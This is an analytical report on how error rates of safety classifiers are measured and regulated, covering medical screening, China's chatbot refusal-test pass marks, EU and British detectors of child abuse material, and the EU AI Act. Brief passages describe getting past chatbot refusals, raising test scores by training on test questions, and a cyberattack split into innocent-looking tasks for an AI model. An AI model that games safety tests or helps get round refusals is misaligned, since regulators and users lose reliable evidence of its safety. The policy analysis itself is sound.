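In ordinary practice, doctors mostly follow up the patients a classifier flags. Suppose the eye software screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have the disease, and catches 475 of those cases. If specialists examine only the flagged patients, they confirm 475 cases and find no misses. If five of the 25 missed patients return with symptoms within a year, the miss rate appears to be 5 out of 480, or about 1 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. Some of the remaining 20 may move away or die of something else before anyone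 diagnoses them.

As with a misuse filter, the remedy is to have specialists check a random sample of the photographs the software passed. If the software wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people, specialists would have to read about 340 passed photographs to find one miss.

Treatment can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm. If a model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the record shows an alert followed by no deterioration. Retraining the model on such records could train it not to flag the kinds of patients it helped most.

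Even careful follow-up takes years when a disease develops slowly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them. In the AI group of 53,043 women, screening found 338 cancers, and another 82 appeared in the two years before the next screening. Screening therefore caught 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8 percent in the group without AI.

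Nobody knew about those 82 women on the day of screening. The figure of 82 out of 420 also isn't the AI's own miss rate. Radiologists read every scan, so they may have dismissed some cancers that the AI detected, and other cancers may have started to grow after the screening. Specialists would have to re-examine the original scans to separate these cases, and they might disagree about what was visible at the time.

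A two-year wait is awkward for software that changes more often than every two years. A manufacturer that updates its classifier every six months under a change control plan would be about to release the fifth version by the time it had two years of follow-up on patients screened with the first.

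## China's pass rates for generative AI filters and refusals

Chinese standards set pass marks for tests of a chatbot's refusals and for samples of the data used to train the model. The provider collects the test questions in advance and already knows which ones the chatbot should refuse, so it can find failures much sooner than the maker of a medical classifier, who may wait years to learn which patients the classifier missed.

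### The law and the standards

China's binding rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They prohibit various kinds of content but set no failure rates, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

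The numbers come from two other documents. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released TC260-003, a technical document that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It calls for providers to assess themselves against its requirements when they file, and to submit the report. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

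GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, although according to its introduction it supports the filing procedure. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English version.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | None stated | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" | Main text |
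| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | Appendix |
| Training data, checked by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | Appendix |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Main text (sample size in appendix) |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Appendix |

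The pass marks are the same in both documents, but most are less binding in the new one. In 2024 they were all requirements. The Chinese text of the new standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels the appendix with the test methods as informative. The main text still requires 90 percent acceptable answers. For refusals, it requires only that the model refuse questions that are clearly extreme or clearly try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

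An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The provider draws its test questions from three banks. The bank used to test whether answers are acceptable should hold at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks. The other two, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, should each hold at least 500. Providers should update all three at least once a month. Under the 2025 version, the banks should also cover every language the service supports and every type of output, such as text, images and audio.

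### What happens after a failed test

The strictest consequence applies to sources of training data, such as websites and open datasets. The provider must check a random sample before collecting from a source and must not collect if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. After collecting, it must check again and must not train on data that exceeds the limit. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a draft from October 2023 would have required providers to blacklist sources over the limit.

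This rule sets a numerical threshold, a responsible party and a fixed response, but no minimum sample size. Suppose 10 percent of a website's pages are illegal and the provider checks 20 pages at random. There is about a 39 percent chance that the provider will find no more than one illegal page and so may use the site.

The consequences are less certain when a model fails a test. Under the 2024 document, the provider marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If its measures fall short, it must explain why and how it plans to meet the requirement later. If the provider did the assessment itself, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative. When measures fall short, the report concludes that the service partially meets the requirements. The document does not specify whether such a service can complete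 its filing, so the regulator must decide. The 2025 standard classes a service that misses any of these thresholds as non-compliant, but does not specify what the provider must do next.

A provider that skips a required filing breaches the Interim Measures. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction by a deadline. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

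By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), up from 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The notice gives no figures for services that failed, so it does not show how strictly officials apply the pass marks. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

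Another 955 applications had registered with a local office, a simpler procedure open to applications that directly call a model already on file. An application can change a model's behaviour by adding its own instructions, so the refusal rate measured for the filed model may not hold for every application built on it.

### How well 300 questions measure a refusal rate

The refusal test works like acceptance sampling in factories, where an inspector checks a random sample from a batch of goods and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains too many defects. With 300 questions and a pass mark of 95 percent, the model must refuse at least 285, so it can wrongly answer up to 15.

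If the model refuses each question independently with probability *r*, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(300, *i*) × (1 − *r*)^*i* × *r*^(300 − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to 15

| True refusal rate | Wrong answers expected in 300 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9 | 98% |
| 96% | 12 | 85% |
| 95% | 15 | 57% |
| 94% | 18 | 28% |
| 93% | 21 | 10% |
| 90% | 30 | 0.1% |

The test reliably rejects a model that refuses only 90 percent of the questions, but one in ten models with a true refusal rate of 93 percent would pass. Using 500 questions would reduce that to about 4 percent. A model with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would pass a little more than half the time, however many questions the provider added, because its score is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it.

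A pass therefore does not prove that the true rate is at least 95 percent. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the standard would have to allow no more than 8 wrong answers in 300. Good models would then often fail unless the provider used a larger sample. With 300 questions, a model with a true refusal rate of 97 percent would pass only about 45 percent of the time.

Neither document limits the number of attempts, so a provider that fails can also try again. A model with a true rate of 93 percent has about a 42 percent chance of passing at least one of five tests, each with fresh questions. Repeated attempts are also a problem for the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.

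The human check of training data is much more precise because it uses 4,000 items. Data with 5 percent illegal content fails the check more than 99 percent of the time, even though the limit is 4 percent.

### Limits on refusing too little and too much

To pass both refusal tests, a model has to tell the two kinds of question apart. A model that refuses everything passes the first test but fails the second. Refusing at random would also fail at least one test, because the model would refuse about the same share of both banks.

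The provider's second question bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each subject needs at least 20 questions, so a filter that blocked every mention of politics or ethnicity would probably fail.

Chance affects the result of each test, so a model exactly at both limits, refusing 95 percent of one bank and 5 percent of the other, would pass both only about a third of the time.

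A limit of 5 percent would be very loose for ordinary traffic. If one request in a thousand should be refused, a model exactly at both limits would refuse about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. The real ratio is probably much lower, because most users ask about less sensitive subjects than those in the question bank. Measuring it would take a random sample of real requests, which the standard does not require.

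The provider also has to decide what counts as a refusal, because neither document defines the term. A chatbot might, for example, change the subject or give a vague answer that omits the harmful part. The documents also don't explain how to count a question that a separate filter blocks before it reaches the model.

### Filters without a miss rate

Both documents require providers to screen users' input with keywords, classifiers or other methods, but neither sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for this filter. Instead, they say the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, and the classifiers should cover all 31 risks. A long list can still miss a new slang term, and a classifier can cover a risk but catch few examples of it.

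The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any other processing, so it doesn't measure the filters either. If a provider's model just passes and a second filter stops 80 percent of the unacceptable answers, users will get unacceptable answers to 2 percent of questions like those in the test. If the filter stops only 20 percent, they will get them to 8 percent, even though the service has the same score.

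The limits on illegal content in training data imply only a low minimum performance for the filter that cleans it. A source may contain up to 5 percent illegal content before filtering, and the filtered data still passes if human reviewers find up to 4 percent. A filter could bring a source from 5 percent to 4 percent by removing about a fifth of the illegal items, provided it removed no harmless ones.

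The keyword or classifier check has a higher pass mark, 98 percent, but how strict it is depends on the tool. A tool that recognises half of the illegal items will report 2 percent in data that contains 4 percent. Neither document rules out using the same classifier to clean the data and then to check it, in which case the check will find almost nothing because the classifier has already removed everything it can recognise.

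The 2024 document set one trigger value for a live filter, though it applied to users. If someone entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider had to take measures such as suspending the service for that person. The risk of wrongly triggering this rule depends heavily on the filter's false-alarm rate. Suppose a user sends 100 harmless messages a day and the filter's mistakes are independent. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, the user has about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching five flags in a day. At 2 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the trigger value, as long as they publish the rule.

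### What a question bank can and cannot show

A question bank gives the refusal rate a known denominator and lets the provider compare two versions of a model on the same questions. But the provider decides what goes into the bank, and the result applies only to similar questions.

A model can also pass on average while failing completely on one subject. The bank of questions to refuse must include at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks. Suppose a bank of 500 has exactly 20 questions asking the model to promote terrorism or extremism, and the model answers all of them but refuses the other 480. It refuses 96 percent of the bank, and would pass a test on a random sample of 300 questions about 95 percent of the time. The same could happen with a language that makes up 4 percent of the bank, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each language. A separate mark for each risk and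 language would expose these failures, but 20 questions are too few to measure a 95 percent refusal rate. A model with a true rate of 80 percent would still refuse at least 19 of 20 about 7 percent of the time.

Training on the test questions is another way to raise the score without making the model much safer. The 2025 standard suggests that providers build a bank of questions that produce risky answers, use the bank to improve the model, and then retest it. This is sensible if the final test uses different questions, but the standard does not require providers to keep the two sets apart.

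Monthly updates to the test questions help only if enough of them change. Suppose a provider replaces 50 of 500 questions, and the model refuses all 450 old ones but only 30 of the new ones. It scores 96 percent overall and 60 percent on the new questions. The lower score better predicts how the model will handle unfamiliar requests, but the standard does not require providers to report it separately.

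### Political content and safety

Much of the tested content is political. The first group of risks, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. The second group is discrimination. The refusal test covers the 17 risks in these two groups. The other 14 risks concern commercial violations, other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

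CSET notes that other countries also recognise some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data, while the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its tightly censored internet. A refusal rate of 95 percent may therefore partly measure how well a model follows censorship rules. An accurate account of a historical event counts as a failure if reviewers decide that it harms the country's image.

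This also makes the failure rate harder to interpret. Whether a sentence damages a country's image is a matter of judgment, unlike how quickly a valve must open, which engineers can agree on in advance. Each provider writes its own procedures for making that judgment, so two providers could report different rates for identical answers. A change in official policy could also suddenly turn an acceptable answer into a failure.

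Some non-political dangers have no pass mark. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to AI that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but the 2025 standard leaves out this passage. Neither danger appears by name among the 31 risks, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help someone build such a weapon.

### Testing after launch

Both documents require providers to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after "important" updates to the model. Neither document defines "important" or sets a regular interval for testing an unchanged model. Providers should add new questions to their banks every month, but nothing requires them to run those questions on the live model.

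Providers must also monitor their services, deal promptly with any safety problems they find, and improve the model. The duty to act begins when someone notices a problem, as under Norway's repair rule for offshore operators, rather than at a set failure rate. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop or remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities.

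If users find new wordings that get past a model's refusals after launch, the provider has to correct the illegal answers it discovers. But it does not have to retest the model's refusal rate unless it makes an important update.

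## Detectors of illegal online content in Europe and Britain

EU law requires companies that scan private messages for child sexual abuse to publish error figures from live use every year, but it sets no error level at which they must act. China's standards, by contrast, set pass marks for chatbot tests without requiring anyone to measure a chatbot's failures in live use.

For these detectors, a demand is an illegal image or message. A false alarm is more serious than a chatbot's wrongful refusal to answer a question, because it can lead to a stranger seeing a harmless family photograph, someone losing their account or the police opening an inquiry.

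### How the detectors work

Companies use hash matching to find known illegal images, but it cannot find new ones. A program turns each image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds copies that someone has cropped, resized or filtered.

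The most widely used tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), tests suggest a false-alarm rate of no more than one in 50 billion. The Commission does not specify whether this rate is per image or per comparison between an image and a single hash. If it is per comparison, checking each image against a list of a million hashes would produce about one false match per 50,000 images.

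Companies look for new images with classifiers trained on examples. Other classifiers score conversations for patterns that suggest grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Conversations that score above a cut-off go to human reviewers.

### What EU law requires

Regulation 2021/1232 is a temporary exception to the EU's rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications. It lets webmail and messaging companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. Their technology must limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", and they must provide human oversight and promptly put right the consequences of any errors. By 31 January each year, they must publish a report that includes the number and ratio of false positives for the technologies they use.

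The phrase "to the maximum extent possible" is demanding but sets no numerical limit. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in a million could be in breach if the company could easily improve it, even though one that wrongly flags one in ten thousand could comply if nothing better exists. The required error ratios cover only false positives, so a company does not have to publish its miss rate.

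The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, has a broader reporting duty, which requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It, too, sets no error rate at which a platform must repair a detector or switch it off.

### What the companies reported

Five companies reported under the temporary exception for 2023 and 2024.

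| Company | 2023 | 2024 | How the company calculated the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all flags (hash matching only) |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after appeal, divided by items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, divided by appeals |
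| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data, according to the company |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action, divided by all such flags |

These figures are a poor guide to which company has the best detector. Meta counts an error only if a user appeals and wins, so every decision that nobody appealed counts as correct. In 2023, users appealed about 7 percent of Meta's decisions and won 4.6 percent of those appeals. If the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, Meta's error ratio would be 4.6 percent instead of the published 0.32 percent. The true figure is probably lower than 4.6 percent, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

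LinkedIn's figure of zero is not evidence of accuracy either, because the company found only two illegal images in 2023 and one in 2024, out of more than 20 million scanned each year from the EU. Microsoft reported reversing decisions on 34 items but gave no ratio.

Google also uses classifiers to look for new images, but its ratio covers only hash matching, so the public has no error figure for the classifiers.

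The Commission's first review, in December 2023, found that the companies' data were not comparable. In November 2024 the Commission adopted a standard reporting form, but none of the five companies used it for their 2024 reports. They argued that it came too late in the reporting period. None gave separate error figures for each technology, and only LinkedIn and Microsoft disclosed how much content they had scanned.

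### Why nearly every flag can be wrong

Google and Yubo measured the share of flags that were wrong. The false-alarm rate is instead the share of harmless items that were flagged, so the two figures can differ greatly when illegal content is rare.

Suppose a service carries a billion images, 1,000 of them illegal, and its detector catches all 1,000. If the detector's false-alarm rate is one in a thousand, it also flags about a million harmless images, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

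In general, if π is the share of items that are illegal, *s* the share of illegal items that the detector catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

The next table applies this to the same billion images.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
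| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99% |

One illegal item per million is realistic for some services. Microsoft identified 2.7 items per million as abuse material in both years, although the real share could be higher because its detectors miss some.

The formula also shows why a developer's accuracy claim may not hold in use. The Commission cites Thorn, which makes detection tools, for a classifier that can reach 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Both figures can be true only if at least 9 percent of the test items are illegal. On a service where one item in a million is illegal, about one in a thousand of the classifier's flags would be correct at the same setting.

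The companies' actual results are much better than this. Reviewers confirmed about 99 percent of Google's hash matches, which is possible because hash matching has a very low false-alarm rate. Moderators acted on 87 percent of Yubo's grooming flags in 2024. Either grooming is far more common on Yubo than one case in a million, or its classifier's false-alarm rate is far below one in a thousand. Yubo did not report how many conversations it scanned, so outsiders cannot tell which.

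A service can reduce false alarms by running a second detector on everything the first one flags. If the second also wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand, independently of the first, the million false alarms fall to a thousand and half the remaining flags are correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same images. The service could also scan only accounts it has grounds to suspect. If one item in a thousand on those accounts is illegal, half of the flags from a single detector would be correct.

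### The dispute over privacy and child protection

More than 800 scientists and researchers argued in an open letter to the European Parliament that no current system can reliably detect known or new abuse material across hundreds of millions of users. According to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026), they warned of high rates of false positives and false negatives. Human review can stop a false alarm from reaching the police, but it does not fully answer the privacy objection, because the reviewer still sees the private picture.

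Supporters of scanning point to the children it helps find. The Commission counts thousands of children identified in the period it reviewed and millions of images and videos taken out of circulation. It also found that reviewers confirm the vast majority of what the detectors flag. Supporters consider a small number of mistaken flags, which people can correct, acceptable for the sake of stopping abuse that may still be going on.

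Less scanning can also leave abuse unreported. Reports concerning the EU fell by 30 percent in 2024, to about 950,000. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives these reports, attributes part of the fall to messaging services that stopped scanning when they adopted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The fall in reports therefore does not necessarily mean that there was less abuse.

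The available data cannot settle the argument. Several countries sent the Commission incomplete figures, and it could not establish a clear link between companies' reports and convictions. Sweden noted that some reports do not describe crimes under Swedish law, so even a flag that a company's reviewers confirm may be a false alarm for the police. The Commission acknowledged that it had too little data for a definitive answer on whether the exception is proportionate, but saw no indication that it is disproportionate. The privacy campaigner Patrick Breyer disputes this reasoning in *Chat control evaluation report*, arguing that a restriction of fundamental rights needs positive evidence. He has the stronger case on the evidence, since the Commission had no miss rates and no comparable error rates, but that does not show that scanning does more harm than good.

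The dispute nearly ended the exception in 2026. In March, the European Parliament wanted to keep it only until August 2027 and to exclude encrypted messages. Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* would let companies look for new images or grooming only in targeted cases, after a concrete report. Parliament was trying to control errors by limiting where companies could use classifiers, without setting a maximum error rate.

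Talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed. Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exception lapsed after 3 April. The Council tried again in July. In Parliament, 314 members voted to reject its text and 276 to keep it, but rejection needed an absolute majority of 361, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*. Parliament instead amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, and the Council accepted this on 23 July.

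The reinstated exception lets companies scan unencrypted messages again until 3 April 2028 (The Brussels Times, *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*). It still covers grooming as well as images. A permanent law is meant to replace it, but Parliament and the Council were still negotiating one in July (Bicer, 2026, *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*).

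### Britain's accuracy standards

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, two ways to get companies to use detectors. The milder one is a code of practice. A company that follows the code complies with the corresponding duties, but it may take other measures if it can show that they work equally well.

The codes already recommend hash matching for known abuse images. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) extended this recommendation to more services and added hash matching for terrorism content. It also recommended that certain services use technology to detect new abuse images. These additions still have to go through Parliament. Ofcom told TechRadar that its measures do not recommend scanning private communications (*Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*).

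The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider a technology's accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias before recommending it in a code of practice, but sets no maximum error rate. In 2025, Ofcom proposed that companies assess whether accurate and effective technology exists for various harms, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime* (2025). Ofcom plans to consult on detectors for a broader range of harms in spring 2027.

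Ofcom's stronger power is to issue a Technology Notice, an order to use an accredited detector. For child sexual abuse content, the order can also cover private messages. An accredited detector must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government published in September 2026. The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) contains several pass marks, but they apply to the developer's evidence.

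Under the draft, assessors give each answer in the application five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. They convert the points into a score out of 100. The pass mark for the section on performance metrics is 80. If that section had five questions, a developer with four robust answers and one limited one would get 21 of 25 points, score 84 and pass. A developer with three robust answers and two limited ones would score 68 and fail.

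A detector that misses 40 percent of illegal images could in principle pass, if thorough tests show that it can detect such content and that it suits the services it was built for. This is possible because a score of 84 is not a detection rate. The other sections need at least 40 points each, and each of the four groups of sections (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability) needs at least 60. The draft also requires a weighted average of 60 across the groups, which is redundant because four scores of at least 60 cannot average less.

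Developers must test the false-positive rate, Ofcom's term for the false-alarm rate. In the billion-image example, the detector's false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, but its error ratio by Google's method is 99.9 percent. A reader who compared a British figure with an EU one could therefore be wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

In 2024, Ofcom proposed calculating benchmark thresholds if it decided to have detectors tested independently. In May 2026 it rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Britain's National Crime Agency had asked for test sets with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless content. Ofcom replied that its standards don't require a particular dataset or a fixed ratio, although it expects detectors to work mostly on harmless material. Developers can therefore report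 precision from test sets with very different shares of illegal content, so those figures will not be comparable.

### Disclosure without a trigger value

One in five of Yubo's grooming flags led to no action in 2023, and about one in eight in 2024. The duty to limit errors was the same in both years and would not have changed if the rate had risen to one in two. A regulator who wanted Yubo to act would first have had to show that a lower rate was possible.

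Publication is also slow. If a detector got worse in January 2023, the company had until 31 January 2024 to report it, and the Commission's review of the 2023 figures appeared in November 2025. Outsiders can use the data, as Breyer did, but they cannot order a company to fix its detector.

A trigger value for false alarms would be fairly easy to add, because moderators already check the flags. For example, a rule could require a company to investigate and report within 30 days if moderators rejected 50 or more of 300 randomly chosen flags in a quarter. If 13 percent of the company's flags were normally wrong, it would reach the trigger by chance in about 4 percent of quarters. If that share rose to 20 percent, the company would reach the trigger in about 94 percent of quarters.

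Such a rule would have two weaknesses. The share of wrong flags depends on how common illegal content is, so it can rise even if the detector stays the same. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, half of the flags are wrong when one item in a million is illegal, and two-thirds are wrong when illegal content falls by half. A company could also stay below the trigger by raising its cut-off for flagging content, but the detector would then miss more illegal content.

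To prevent this, the regulator would need a second trigger value for misses. Measuring misses requires a test set of illegal images, and the National Crime Agency has asked who could lawfully supply, check and store one.

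## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) obliges companies to correct or withdraw a faulty safety component but, like the EU's rules on message scanning, sets no failure rate at which this duty begins. The company that develops the component chooses the figure against which others will judge it.

### Which safety components the Act covers

The Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both conditions and clarified that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. According to the preamble, the old wording risked putting too many systems in the strictest category.

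The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, determines the intended purpose. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or other aims unrelated to safety. But a provider cannot avoid the rules by relabelling a component, because any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The definition covers a camera that stops a machine when somebody comes too close, but not one that counts people to adjust a building's heating.

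A safety component is "high-risk", and subject to the duties described below, if it belongs to a product that an independent body must assess under EU product law, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if it helps to run infrastructure listed in the Act, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. A chatbot's weapons filter appears to meet the definition of a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent harm to people, but it meets neither condition for being high-risk.

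The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | New definition of a safety component |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on certain systems that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the Act's own list (previously 2 August 2026) |
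| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The new exclusions in Article 6 apply from the last of these dates, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. However, that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them do not apply yet, so it probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

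A provider that sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage repairs, because a provider that fixes an ageing detector by retraining its classifier would take on all the new duties if retraining counts as a significant change.

### From acceptable risk to withdrawal

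The amending law left most of the main duties unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. For a high-risk system, the duties form a chain:

1. Before sale, the provider must reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance (Article 9).
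2. The provider declares the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15).
3. After sale, the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life (Article 72). The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, monitors it according to the instructions (Article 26).
4. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.
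5. If the provider has reason to think that the system does not conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities, again immediately (Article 20).
6. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it (Article 73).
7. If a national authority finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system (Article 79).

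A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, such as by retraining the classifier, before informing the authorities.

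Under the EU AI Act, non-conformity, a risk or a serious incident can oblige somebody to act, but none of these is defined as a failure rate. A system "presents a risk" if it could harm people to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, which is a matter of judgment. A working trigger has five parts: a definition of failure, a count of demands on the component, a time window, a threshold and a required response. The Act specifies only the response in detail, including who must act, what they must do and by when. It leaves the other four parts to the provider.

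The thresholds in Article 9 come closest to a trigger value, but the provider sets them and they apply to tests. If performance later falls below a threshold, someone still has to decide whether the system no longer conforms.

### How the provider chooses the figure

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that the article leaves to the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what score is good enough.

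The first choice alone can hide a dangerous component. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 percent. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. High accuracy can also hide missed detections by a camera that looks for people near a machine. Suppose the camera checks a million images, 10,000 of which show a person, and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others. If it misses 0.1 percent of the people, it makes 1,000 errors in total and its accuracy is 99.9 percent. If it misses 0.5 percent, it makes 1,040 errors and its accuracy still rounds to 99.9 percent. Only a declared miss rate would show that the camera now misses five times as many people.

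The last choice has no technical answer. A provider could compare its system with an average human or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a melanoma detector would have to outperform dermatologists if it replaced their check-ups, but could perform less well if it only supplemented visits to a family doctor. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for such varied uses.

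This is a good argument against one number for all high-risk systems, but it does not rule out a number for each use. The FAA, for example, sets different limits on engine shutdown rates for different diversion times. A regulator could likewise set a maximum miss rate for person detectors on one type of machine, if it had enough data.

As with medical software, a provider that declares a lenient failure rate is less likely to have to act later. If it instead declares a strict miss rate of 0.1 percent and the detector misses 0.5 percent, an authority can argue that the system no longer performs consistently. The provider's technical documentation must justify the choice of metrics, but that requirement does not guarantee a strict limit.

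### What the standards and guidance add

Companies can follow harmonised standards to show that they comply with the Act. The European standards bodies write these standards, and the European Commission reviews them before citing them in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows a cited standard meets the requirements it covers.

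Few of these standards were ready by July 2026. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, Luxembourg, 2026) listed a published standard on quality management, but the standards on risk management and the accuracy of computer vision were still drafts.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a general standard cannot specify these levels because how much error people can tolerate depends on the sector. It proposes a general standard for methods, with additional standards that set thresholds for particular uses, such as clinical decision support. Until such standards exist, a provider could follow every step of the risk process and still choose a lenient limit.

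The Commission also published draft guidance on serious incidents, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and that the Commission expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Another firm, Jones Walker, highlights the reporting deadlines, which range from two to 15 days.

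*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one harmful event. It cites a cyberattack in which the attackers split their work into tasks for Anthropic's Claude model that each looked innocent. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident.

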